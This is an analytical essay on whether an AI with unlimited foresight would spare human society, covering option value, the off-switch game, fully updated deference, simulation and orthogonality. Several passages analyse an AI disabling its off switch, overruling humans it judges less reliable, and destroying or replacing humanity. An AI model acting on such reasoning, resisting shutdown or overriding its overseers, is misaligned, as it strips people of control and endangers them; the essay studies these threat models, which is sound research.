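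The commenter is right, and the two-period model explains why. The AI has a reason to wait because it might learn something, and it loses that reason once it has learned it. A defender can't reply that the AI would probably discover a use for people, because the AI has already allowed for that possibility. If it thinks there is a 4 per cent chance of discovering a use, it also thinks there is a 96 per cent chance of discovering that there is none.

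The letter could still do some good, because a delay might give people time to become useful or to find another way of protecting themselves. But the letter's argument gets weaker as the AI gets better at prediction, whereas the foresight argument is supposed to get stronger.

### When learning favours haste

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, proves that the prospect of learning more favours caution when the choice is all or nothing, though it doesn't always do so otherwise. In the all-or-nothing case, converting everything now is worth the same however much the agent will learn, while waiting is worth no less if it will learn more. The prospect of learning more can therefore move the agent from converting to waiting, but never from waiting to converting.

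Many irreversible choices are about how much to do, and for these the prospect of learning more does not always lead to caution. Epstein considers a planner who decides how much farmland to pave over for highways, and finds that the planner paves less when more information is on the way. He also considers someone deciding how much wealth to spend now and how much to save. Spending is irreversible too, but the prospect of learning more may lead the person to spend more or less, depending on their preferences.

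Expecting to learn more later could encourage spending now. A household expects either a flood, for which it would need a pump costing 300, or a hard winter, for which it would need a heater costing 300. If it won't know which is coming before it has to buy, it has to save 600 to be safe. If it will find out in time, it needs to save only 300 and can spend the other 300 today, though it can't get that money back.

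*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the link between learning and caution holds more widely than economists had recognised. But the link fails when people are unwilling to accept less in one period in exchange for more in another.

An agent would also face choices of degree, such as how much of the world's land and energy to leave to people. Given Epstein's result on all-or-nothing choices, an uncertain agent might refrain from destroying human society outright, but the result doesn't generally guarantee that the agent would also take less of what people live on.

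How the agent can learn also matters. In Arrow and Fisher's model, information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. If the only way to learn about an irreversible act is to begin it, uncertainty becomes a reason to begin. Fisher and Hanemann think such cases are unusual in conservation, because biologists can study a forest without felling it.

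An agent could study people without harming them, which favours leaving them alone. But if it wanted to know how well a planet-sized computer would work, it might have to build part of one.

### A machine that lets people switch it off

Some AI researchers have tried to design the same kind of caution into machines. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. It can act without asking, which yields U, switch itself off, which yields 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

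A perfectly rational human lets the robot act if U is positive and stops it if U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). Without asking, the robot can do no better than max(E[U], 0). Its incentive to defer is the difference:

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This has the same form as quasi-option value, in which an agent that learns before choosing does at least as well on average as one that must choose first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a similar comparison with the value of information. They prove that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and it is strictly positive whenever the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

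*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If he asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she says yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. Rob therefore asks, because asking is worth 8 more than booking without asking.

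Now suppose that Rob gets to know Alice better. His best estimate stays at 10, but the range of possible values shrinks.

| What Rob thinks the booking could be worth | Book without asking | Ask first | Incentive to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −20 to 40 | 10 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| −10 to 30 | 10 | 11.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 to 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| exactly 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If Rob is certain of U, then E[max(U, 0)] and max(E[U], 0) both equal max(U, 0), so Δ = 0. The incentive reaches zero even before he is certain, once he knows that Alice won't be worse off, because her answer then can't change what he should do.

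At that point, he is indifferent between asking and not asking if Alice never makes mistakes. If she might make one, he has a reason not to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch, because the car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't.

They also derive a formula for a human who sometimes makes the wrong choice. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

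Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises slightly, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her judgement, and the second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random. As the robot becomes more certain, σ² approaches zero and only the loss remains.

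*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) simplifies the game to two probabilities, the robot's estimate of which of two actions the human prefers and the chance that the human acts rationally. If the right action is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the robot should defer only when the human is more likely to be right than the robot is. A robot that is 99 per cent sure of its choice would overrule a human who is right 98 per cent of the time.

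A quasi-omniscient agent would be an extreme version of the car with the toddler. It would already know how people would respond to every proposal, so it would learn nothing from asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knows exactly what people want might need an off switch, because people might know something else that it doesn't. That reason wouldn't apply to this agent either, because it would already know all the consequences of its acts.

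### Learning without obeying

Even an uncertain agent that is keen to learn from people may not want to obey them. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to Alice. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average and asking first is worth 40.5, so he asks. Neth then supposes that Alice's answer is sometimes misleading, because Rob mishears her, or she lies or deceives herself. If the chance of a misleading answer is above about 1.2 per cent, Rob does better by booking without asking.

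With a 2 per cent chance, Rob would book even if he heard her say no, because he would think the answer more likely to be misleading than his general confidence would suggest, and the hotel would still be worth booking on average. He doesn't mind hearing her answer, but he doesn't want to be bound by it, and the off-switch game requires him to be. Neth explains that deferring gives the robot information but also takes away one of its options.

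Neth applies the point to permanent changes. In another of Russell's examples, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky orange for ever. If the robot is confident that the plan is good and thinks that people might wrongly reject it, it may go ahead without asking, even though it is still uncertain and knows that nobody could change the sky back.

Neth also doubts that every AI would value learning. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never hurts an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain to revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may prefer not to know, because the evidence might mislead it. Neth argues that a sophisticated AI would allow for faults in its own reasoning, so Good's proof would not apply to it.

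*The Oversight Game* (2025) reports that Garber and colleagues extended the off-switch game to cases where the robot and the human each know things the other doesn't. In some of these cases, a robot that wants exactly what the human wants still resists being switched off.

Another objection is that an AI may have sources of information other than people. In the original game, the robot can learn about U only by letting the human decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if it could learn about U in some other way, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then choose for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general argument against relying on uncertainty to keep an AI under control.

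Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI is trying to satisfy the right utility function but has two equally likely candidates. It believes that people know which one is right. If it lets people switch it off, they will achieve an outcome worth 60 by the right function. If it stays on and pursues a compromise between the two, it will achieve 50. If these were its only options, it should let people switch it off. But it might also avoid being switched off, watch people until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that function far more effectively than they could, achieving 90. The more the AI thinks it could learn from people, the more attractive this plan becomes.

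Foresight makes the problem more urgent, because an AI may stop deferring to humans well before it has learned which utility function to adopt. Arbital argues that if the AI can predict that it would want to run things without human interference once it had seen all the evidence, it has reason to behave that way now. It doesn't need to know which utility function it will settle on, only that it will do better by staying on, whichever one it is.

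One reply is that an AI that knew exactly what people want, and wanted it too, could safely ignore the switch. Arbital agrees, but reports that as of 2017 nobody had a workable formal proposal for giving an AI the right goal in this way. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a plain-language account of the dispute, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI isn't sure which colour that is, so it may well watch and question people to find out, but nothing it learns about colours will make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

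### Deference that doesn't depend on ignorance

The result of the off-switch game therefore depends on the AI's goal as well as its uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) notes that the result applies only to an AI that is trying to do what is best for a human, and that giving an AI this aim is a difficult open problem. A squiggle maximiser that saw someone reaching for its off switch would learn something about that person's wishes, but nothing about how to make squiggles.

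Some recent proposals try to make an AI accept being switched off without keeping it uncertain. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five separate utility functions in a strict order of priority. Deferring to people and preserving their access to the off switch rank above its ordinary task, so no amount of success at the task can compensate for disabling the switch. Nayebi proves that such an agent defers in a version of the off-switch game in which neither side sees everything.

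*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that uses incomplete preferences instead. His agent has no preference between a shorter and a longer run, so it has no reason to resist being switched off early. The agent doesn't need to be uncertain about its goal either.

Researchers disagree about whether a safe AI needs uncertainty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that it does, and that it needs incomplete preferences too. An agent with complete foresight, though, could defer to people only in the way Nayebi and Thornley propose. If it let people switch it off, it would do so because of how its preferences were arranged.

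## Whether human society would be irreplaceable to such an agent

Premise 3 is that ending human society would be irreversible. Whether it would be depends on who is trying to reverse it. People couldn't, since none would be left. But an agent with good enough records of humanity, and the means to use them, might be able to restore it, much as a photo studio that still has the negative can replace a family's only copy of a photograph after a house fire.

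### What the agent could restore

To restore human society, an agent would need to know what that society was like and have the power to rebuild it. Unlimited foresight doesn't include power, so the agent might know exactly how to rebuild society and still be unable to do it. But if any available act would bring back a society like the old one, the agent would know which act it is. So if foresight affects premise 3 at all, it makes the loss easier to reverse.

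The cost of rebuilding also matters, because a loss is irreversible if the agent could restore the thing only at a cost it wouldn't accept. Suppose that an agent will need human society in T years and has no use for it until then. Keeping society going costs the agent K a year, storing a complete record costs S a year, and rebuilding costs R at the end. If the agent doesn't discount, destroying society and rebuilding it later is cheaper when

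R + S × T < K × T, or T > R / (K − S)

With invented values of K = 1, S = 0.01 and R = 500, rebuilding society when it is needed costs less than keeping it if the agent won't need it until more than about 505 years from now. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, the threshold falls to about 181 years, because the savings start at once and the cost of rebuilding comes at the end. An agent that will never need people avoids the cost of rebuilding altogether.

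Many people would say that a rebuilt person is only a copy and that the original is still dead. An agent that valued these particular people for their own sake might agree, and premise 3 would then be true for it. But the agent would be protecting them because of its values, and an agent with the same foresight but different values might be satisfied with copies.

The 2023 open letter credits Turchin with the idea of asking an AI to kill people only if it could bring them back. His own text has a section headed "Kill us in reversible way", but elsewhere in it he calls exterminating humanity irreversible "by definition", which can't be right if an AI could bring back the people it killed.

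The request makes sense as a last resort, because an AI that can revive people might one day do so. But it weakens the letter's argument for keeping options open, because an AI that can bring people back can correct the mistake of killing them. The letter adds that people would be less inclined to trust an AI that had killed and revived them, but this matters only if the AI needs their trust. A quasi-omniscient agent would also know whether it would ever want people again. If it wouldn't, it would have no reason to spend resources on the records.

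### Evidence about aliens

A record can replace human society only if it contains everything the agent wants from that society. Some writers argue that no record could, because living people would always have more to teach.

One participant in Sotala's 2012 discussion expected superintelligences to study human history for clues about hostile aliens. Such aliens could threaten a machine's existence whatever its goal, so even a machine whose only goal was gold atoms would have a reason to study its origins. The participant thought humans were such a deep clue that the study could continue for billions of years, but did not expect every superintelligence to undertake it.

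Others in the discussion were unconvinced. One thought that a single generation of living people would provide more than enough data. Another suggested that an AI might learn more from the history of AIs, or from new life forms designed to test a hypothesis. A third expected each further round of research to yield less, and noted that a research motive would not ensure that people lived well, since accurate re-enactments of history would include many short and miserable lives.

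The participant replied that history is "valuable, and irreplaceable if lost", and that early wars might destroy it before anyone had properly backed it up. But an AI that can back up human history doesn't need to keep the humans. The argument is a good reason to keep an archive, and perhaps to run historical simulations, which the participant also expected. A quasi-omniscient agent wouldn't need even the archive for this purpose, because it would already know what would happen if it sent a probe to a particular star, including whether anyone there would attack it.

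### Would a curious machine keep people?

Elon Musk bases his version of the argument on curiosity. In his 2023 talk about xAI, he said that humanity is probably more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*).

Musk gave a fuller explanation in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that an AI that eliminated humanity would gain only a tiny increase in robots, all identical, and would lose "the information associated with humanity" and the chance to see how humanity develops. He presented this as a matter of probability and did not claim that an AI would certainly spare humanity.

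Patel objected that humans are also trying to understand the universe, and they aren't expanding the territory of chimpanzees. Musk answered that people could exterminate chimpanzees but have chosen to give them protected zones. Patel also asked why an AI would find humans more interesting than whatever it could turn them into. Musk replied that variety matters as well as numbers, so more copies of the same robot would add little. That is a reason for a curious AI to want variety, but it doesn't show that humans would be among the varieties it chose.

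Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, doubts that an AI's curiosity about people would be good for them. He says many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and this is usually bad for the flies. A curious AI might make half of humanity flourish and the other half suffer, as a control group. It might also lose interest. Scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy rats to see what would happen, but once they knew, they went back to experiments such as timing how long rats struggle before they drown. Alexander predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and run simulations, most of them crude, until it moved on to something else.

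Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that an AI would be curious. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they point out that chess programs win without feeling any will to win. A superintelligence could likewise investigate the world without feeling fascinated by it. They argue that even if it did seek out interesting minds, it could build some that it would find more interesting than human ones.

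### Too complex to copy

*AI Needs Us?* argues that people are too complex for an AI to replace with a model, and compares predicting society to predicting a game of snooker. Citing work by the physicist Michael Berry, it says that predicting the ninth collision between the balls requires accounting for the gravity of a person standing beside the table, and that predicting the 56th requires including every elementary particle in the universe.

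The essay accepts that a rough model of people would be good enough for routine purposes, but argues that a small invention or cultural shift could make the model inaccurate. These rare events are a reason to keep a whole society, because a hundred people in an enclosure are unlikely to produce an industrial revolution.

Complexity doesn't prevent an agent from recording what people have already done. A list of ten thousand coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself, yet anyone can write it down. Complexity can make the record long and the future hard to predict, but it doesn't guarantee that an agent will be interested. Alexander points out that random noise is more complex than humans, so an AI that valued complexity might replace people with noise.

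Unpredictability would also limit what the agent could restore. If it rebuilt society a thousand years later from an almost perfect record, small errors would soon change the course of events, and the agent could never recover the history the original society would have had. A curious agent might not mind, however, because the rebuilt society would be just as surprising as the first.

One commenter on *AI Needs Us?* thought that an AI would need real people only until it had calibrated its simulations. The essay's author doubted that an AI could ever calibrate them. If the author is right, the AI has a lasting reason to observe people, but it can't foresee what they will do.

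### If the agent can predict people

An agent with unlimited foresight (premise 1) could foresee what people would do if it spared them, so it would learn nothing by watching them. Arguments that the agent would keep human society in order to learn from it are therefore hard to combine with premise 1, since they only work if the agent's foresight is limited.

Suppose first that a quasi-omniscient agent can foresee the results of acts it never performs. A biologist has to give a drug to some mice to learn how they respond. The agent already knows what would happen if it gave them the drug, including what its instruments would show. In the same way, it knows the result of every experiment it could perform on people without performing any of them. It would only have to store the results it wanted before destroying its subjects, because afterwards it could no longer perform those experiments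 and so could no longer foresee their results.

An agent with unlimited foresight might still enjoy watching humanity, just as people reread novels and watch recordings of football matches when they already know the score. But it would then be keeping humans because it liked watching them, and another agent with the same foresight might prefer to watch something else.

If, more realistically, the agent can't foresee what people would do, sparing them might have some quasi-option value, because the agent could learn more before making an irreversible choice. But anyone who relies on this argument has given up the claim that foresight protects people.

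### Prediction by simulation

Human society might still be irreplaceable if the agent could predict people only by simulating each of them in full detail. To foresee humanity's future, it would then have to create another humanity inside its own computers. *AI Needs Us?* quotes a passage in which the novelist Iain M. Banks calls this the simming problem. Simulated people who behaved realistically enough to give useful answers would also hope and suffer, so switching them off would amount to genocide.

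This would do little to protect anyone. The agent has to know how each option turns out before it chooses, so by the time it decides, the simulated people have already lived through their history. It then needs neither the simulation nor the original people. Banks's objection to switching the simulation off is a moral one, so it would stop only an agent that cared about such objections. The agent would also have to simulate the options in which it kills everyone. If simulated people can suffer, its foresight would cause an enormous amount of suffering, even if it then spared the real ones.

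An exact simulation of a society might need more matter and energy than the society itself. If so, an agent that wanted to find out what people would do would use the fewest resources by letting them live and watching. This would be the strongest argument for sparing humans as a source of knowledge, but it applies only to an agent that has to wait and see what happens, and a quasi-omniscient agent doesn't have to.

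It is also unclear whether simulated people would count as humans kept around. One participant in the 2012 discussion complained that the argument about aliens assumed, without defense, that a simulated human is equivalent to a living one. Alexander says that he doesn't know whether simulated humans would be conscious and that the AI wouldn't care. If they weren't conscious, nobody would have survived in any sense that matters to most people.

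If the simulated people were conscious, and the simulation ran indefinitely while they managed their own affairs, they could reasonably be called a human society in another medium. They would still not be living people in the ordinary sense, and the society that the agent had destroyed would still be gone. But the agent wouldn't need such a simulation to make predictions. It could stop a simulation once it had its answer, and a crude one would be enough for many questions. Alexander mentions the computer game SimCity, in which each citizen is just a set of preferences about traffic.

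### How little would be enough

An agent that wants to preserve something of humanity for a particular purpose has no reason to preserve more than that purpose requires. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, Yudkowsky and Soares think it very unlikely that an AI would care about its own history, but suggest that one that did might keep human brains in amber, or a digital file of how people's atoms were arranged. It might also occasionally run copies of people in a controlled setting.

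The most plausible story they know in which humans live on after such an AI takes over is strange. The AI keeps records of the people it killed and sends probes into space to harvest the energy of stars. The probes meet aliens defended by their own superintelligence. Some of the aliens buy a copy of the records and use it to run digital humans for their own purposes, and those humans could then debate whether everyone had really died.

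The table lists six forms of preservation, with the reasons that each would be enough to satisfy.

| Form of preservation | What survives | Reasons that require no more than this |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Writing, films and measurements | Using human history as evidence about aliens; selling information about Earth |
| Genomes | Instructions for building human bodies, without memories or culture | Studying human biology; raising a few people later for experiments |
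| Brain scans | The memories and character of particular people, in storage | Being able to bring the same people back, if the agent also has records and genomes |
| Simulations | Human behaviour, and possibly experience, while the program runs | Predicting what people would do; testing theories about intelligent life |
| A captive population | Living people under the agent's control | Checking simulations against real people; watching small groups |
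| A working society | Living people with their institutions, knowledge and economy | Seeing how a whole society develops, if the agent can't predict it; valuing human society for its own sake |

The conclusion of the foresight argument holds only if the agent keeps a working human society. The table gives two reasons for keeping such a society, but neither follows from unlimited foresight. The first applies only to an agent that can't predict society, so unlimited foresight rules it out. The second depends on what the agent values.

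The line between the last two rows isn't sharp. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* imagined thousands of planets where real people live under a fake sky, as in the film *The Truman Show*. These people could have parliaments, universities and stock exchanges and still be subjects in an experiment. If the agent wanted to compare how different societies develop, it would learn more from such planets than from a single Earth left alone.

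### Living at the agent's pleasure

Even on the original Earth, people might survive only because the agent allowed it. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2023) argues that they would not be free, however well the agent treated them. He begins with a 1970 remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who said that if computers got control, people would survive only if the computers allowed it and, with luck, the computers might keep them as pets.

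Sparrow draws on Philip Pettit's account of freedom, which holds that people are unfree if someone dominates them. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere in the other's choices arbitrarily, without having to take the other's interests or opinions into account. This is true even if it never uses that power. A dog with a kind owner may be free to go anywhere in the house, but only as long as the owner permits it.

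Sparrow argues that power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest its use and, in the end, stop it. On this view, an AI that asked people what they want and then did it could still dominate them. He argues that even a guarantee that the AI would never want to harm anyone isn't enough, because it still could if it wanted to. People would have a strong incentive to please it, and they would find it hard to make plans while worrying about how it might respond.

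This demanding standard implies that a powerful enough agent could make people unfree without ever interfering with them, and Sparrow accepts that. He concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, people should reconsider whether to research AI at all. He also allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets. Someone facing extinction could reasonably accept that arrangement and still agree with him that it would leave them unfree.

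Musk's example of the chimpanzees fits this description. He told Patel that people could exterminate them and have chosen not to. The chimpanzees had no say in that choice, and they couldn't stop people from changing their minds.

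## Whether knowing everything changes what an agent wants

An agent that can already predict people has nothing to learn by keeping them, but it might keep them because it values human society for its own sake. The foresight argument holds only if foresight itself produces that value, so that any agent that knew enough would come to care about people.

### Two agents with the same knowledge

Imagine two quasi-omniscient agents. The guardian values only human lives, and the counter values only marbles. Each has to decide whether to spare human society, and each knows exactly what would follow. (The numbers are invented.)

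| Act | Human lives still to come | Marbles ever made |
|---|---|---|
| Spare human society | 100 billion | 5 trillion |
| Destroy it | 0 | 900 trillion |

The guardian spares people and the counter destroys them, even though they agree about every death, every marble and how much each person would suffer. Neither has a fact to offer that might change the other's mind.

If both agents are possible, complete foresight doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep humans around. Anyone who thinks it does has to show that the counter must be missing some fact or making some mistake in its reasoning, and is therefore impossible.

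The counter is possible if intelligence and goals can vary independently, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls this the orthogonality thesis and claims only that almost any combination of the two could exist in principle. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so unlimited foresight is an extreme form of one part of intelligence, prediction.

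Bostrom draws support from David Hume, who thought that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire. A woman who learns that her train leaves at 6.10 and not 6.30 will hurry only if she wants to catch it. On Hume's view, new facts can help her find a better route, but they give her a reason to go only if they connect with something she already cares about. Knowing that billions of people would die likewise wouldn't move the counter to act differently, because it has no desire to keep them alive.

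*Arguing Orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version of the thesis, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. One of its examples is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that nobody could build because it would need unlimited computing power. AIXI is one of the closest things in computer science to the agent in premise 1, and its designer has to supply the goal separately.

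The thesis doesn't address how common such agents would be. Cooper (2022), in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, objects that people move from this modest claim to the much stronger one that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated. The objection is fair for forecasts of what AI will be like. But the foresight argument is that a sufficiently far-sighted agent would *never* destroy human society, so one possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

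### Could the counter think better of it?

People sometimes reflect on their goals and change them, and a more capable mind might do this better. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual case for fearing AI relies on two different ideas of intelligence. A machine that escaped human control would need general intelligence, which covers everything people can think about, including ethics. The orthogonality thesis is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal one has.

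Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at Go. Writers on AI risk readily suppose that it would realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone might improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it couldn't also realise that killing everyone is bad, or that it should reconsider its goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider these ideas without accepting them. A more intelligent machine is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then it is also false that killing everyone is bad when the number of wins stays the same. Häggström admits that this reading of "bad" favours his side, and that an objective meaning might change the result.

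He also describes what would happen if the machine did reflect on its goal. It would need a standard for judging whether another goal was better, and its only standard is its present goal. If the counter adopted the guardian's goal, it would spare people, and the world would contain 5 trillion marbles instead of 900 trillion, so by its present standard the counter would have a strong reason not to change.

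Foresight strengthens this resistance. An agent with limited foresight might drift into new values because it didn't realise how a conversation or an upgrade would change it. The counter would foresee the change and could avoid it.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never been simply to maximise paperclips. It must also have wanted to adopt worthier goals when it found them. This answer is close to being true by definition, but it rightly requires anyone who disagrees to explain why every agent with complete foresight would start out with that second goal.

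Häggström describes a case in which a pure paperclip maximiser changes its goal. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy the maximiser and every paperclip it comes across unless the maximiser changes its goal to ecosystem preservation. If the maximiser obeys, the other AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximiser obeys because this means more paperclips. Bostrom lists other cases, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. In cases like these, the agent changes its goal because doing so serves its old one, not because it has discovered that ecosystems or bargains matter.

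In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung makes a similar reply to Müller and Cannon. A superintelligence might give the best available answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers without wanting to do what they recommend. Dung also considers the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to moral features of the world may be closely linked to learning to respond to everything else. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. In his summary of the paper, Dung adds the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists of the twentieth century supported the Nazis.

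This evidence comes from humans, who have much in common besides intelligence. It might show that clever people tend to be somewhat kinder, but it gives little idea of what would happen to a mind that started with no interest in people.

### Moral facts that motivate

Dung attributes a more ambitious argument to earlier work by Häggström, from 2018. In outline:

1. There are objective moral truths.
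2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it.

Therefore a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Philosophers call the first claim moral realism and the third moral internalism. Neither view is unusual among specialists in the nature of morality. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of them accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. These figures don't show how many hold both views, and Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

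Bostrom thinks orthogonality could hold even if some beliefs motivate by themselves. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be highly intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien in design that it had nothing like human beliefs and desires. The last two replies are less useful here, because an agent that knew everything would have beliefs, including any motivating ones that were true. *The domain of orthogonality* argues, against Bostrom, that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large share of the possible combinations of intelligence and goals.

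Dung answers that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a professor of ethics gives faultless advice on moral questions but feels no inclination to follow any of it. A strict internalist can accept that such a person could exist, but would say that she isn't sincerely making a moral judgement when she calls cruelty wrong. Perhaps she is only reporting what other people call wrong. Internalism is likewise compatible with a superintelligence that says killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, as long as its statement wasn't a sincere moral judgement.

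If realism and strict internalism are both true, the counter lacks some moral knowledge, because it doesn't sincerely judge that it ought to spare people. But its foresight is still complete. It knows every event that would follow from destroying human society, and the wrongness of the act isn't one of those events. A defender who expanded premise 1 to include moral knowledge would be assuming the concern for people that foresight was supposed to produce, because under strict internalism nobody can have that knowledge without caring.

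Coming to know that humans matter is therefore different from coming to care, at least in the sense of "know" that a predictor needs. Häggström suggests two ways of turning "killing all humans is bad" into a plain statement of fact: it would lead to more violations of the Ten Commandments, or it would lower the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The counter can check either statement. It can also predict what every moral philosopher would say about its plans. To care, it would need a different utility function, such as

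U = M + wL

where M is the number of marbles, L is the number of human lives still to come, and w is how many marbles it counts one life as worth. For the guardian, L is all that matters. For the counter, w is zero. The facts fix M and L for each act, but no fact about marbles or lives fixes w.

A counter that came to care about people might still not care enough to spare them. With the numbers in the table, it would spare them only if w were above 8,950, because destroying them yields 895 trillion extra marbles and ends 100 billion lives. Internalism, as Dung states it, implies only some motivation, which any w above zero would provide. Many internalists hold an even weaker view, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational.

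An agent that knew the moral truth and fully acted on it might not keep humans around. Dung notes that a morally adequate superintelligence might cause human extinction if extinction were morally good. For instance, if morality required maximising pleasure minus suffering, such an agent might replace people with beings that enjoyed life more.

*The Superwisdom Thesis*, a forum essay, tries to avoid this problem by locating value in the structure of the world. It notes that a sphere encloses the most volume for its surface area, and claims that any mind able to recognise such efficiency in geometry must also recognise it in ethics. On this view, the mind would see that turning the living world into computers replaces complexity with uniformity, and would preserve humanity as something objectively valuable. But a sphere is the best shape only for certain purposes. A radiator needs as much surface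 area as possible, and the counter, which knows the same geometry, would use it to pack marbles.

### Would fully rational agents agree?

Baker criticised Michael Smith's account of reasons for relying on a perfectly rational, omniscient adviser. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith counts people as fully rational if they have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberate well enough to make their desires form a coherent whole. He claims that talk of reasons presupposes that all fully rational people would want the same things to happen in the same circumstances. If he is right, the guardian and the counter can't both be fully rational.

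Smith is optimistic that people would converge, but he doesn't claim to have proved it. If they wouldn't, he thinks there are no moral facts of the kind people take themselves to be arguing about. He is optimistic because moral argument often does produce agreement, including on questions such as slavery that once seemed impossible to settle. That is encouraging evidence about humans, whose desires overlap a good deal before they argue. The guardian and the counter have no such overlap, and the counter's desires are already about as coherent as desires can be.

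A goal can be odd enough to look irrational whatever the facts are. Bostrom discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Bostrom grants that this may be irrational, but says the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning.

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) thinks this concedes too little. He borrows a character called Hortense from the philosopher Sharon Street. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save a little on the anaesthetic, but she knows she will be horrified when Tuesday comes and will cancel. She therefore has to plot against herself, perhaps by hiring thugs to drag her to the hospital. Petersen concludes that she is hardly a single agent with a settled plan.

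The counter doesn't have this problem, because it wants marbles as much on Tuesdays as on any other day, and its future selves will be glad of its plans. Some Kantian philosophers, such as Christine Korsgaard, hold that acting consistently is enough to make an agent moral. Petersen reports Allan Gibbard's reply that a Caligula who consistently tried to maximise suffering seems perfectly possible.

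### Learning what the goal is

Petersen's own argument begins with the difficulty of writing down a goal. A goal of making paperclips leaves open whether staples count, whether a clip can be 20 nanometres long, and whether a clip still counts if there is no paper left to clip and nobody left to clip it. If a clip must have some chance of being useful, a maximiser becomes much less dangerous. Nobody could settle all such questions in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

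Petersen argues that a machine can make a vague goal more precise by fitting it together with everything else it believes and wants, without treating any one desire as beyond revision. He is responding to the objection that a machine cannot correct its own goal, because any deeper standard it used would have been its real goal all along, and a change made without a standard would be arbitrary.

He then argues that trying to make its goals coherent would lead a machine to ethics. A program can copy itself, split or rewrite its own code, so its future self is not sharply separate from its descendants. It expects these successors to carry on its goals. Its human designers stand in the same relation to it as it does to its successors, so their intentions help determine what its goal is. The designers have their own predecessors, and no sharp line separates their goals from other people's. A machine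 that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very like ethical reasoning.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that the machine would adopt its designers' intentions because they are relevant. A woman may learn that her grandparents had children because they wanted someone to run the farm. She can fully understand how this helps explain her existence and still want to be a dentist. Likewise, the machine knows what its makers intended, but that knowledge would change its plans only if it already wanted to continue their project.

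Petersen gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, and he admits that his argument might not apply to a goal simple enough to specify exactly. "As many glass spheres as possible, each 16 millimetres across" seems to be such a goal.

### What a fully informed agent would want

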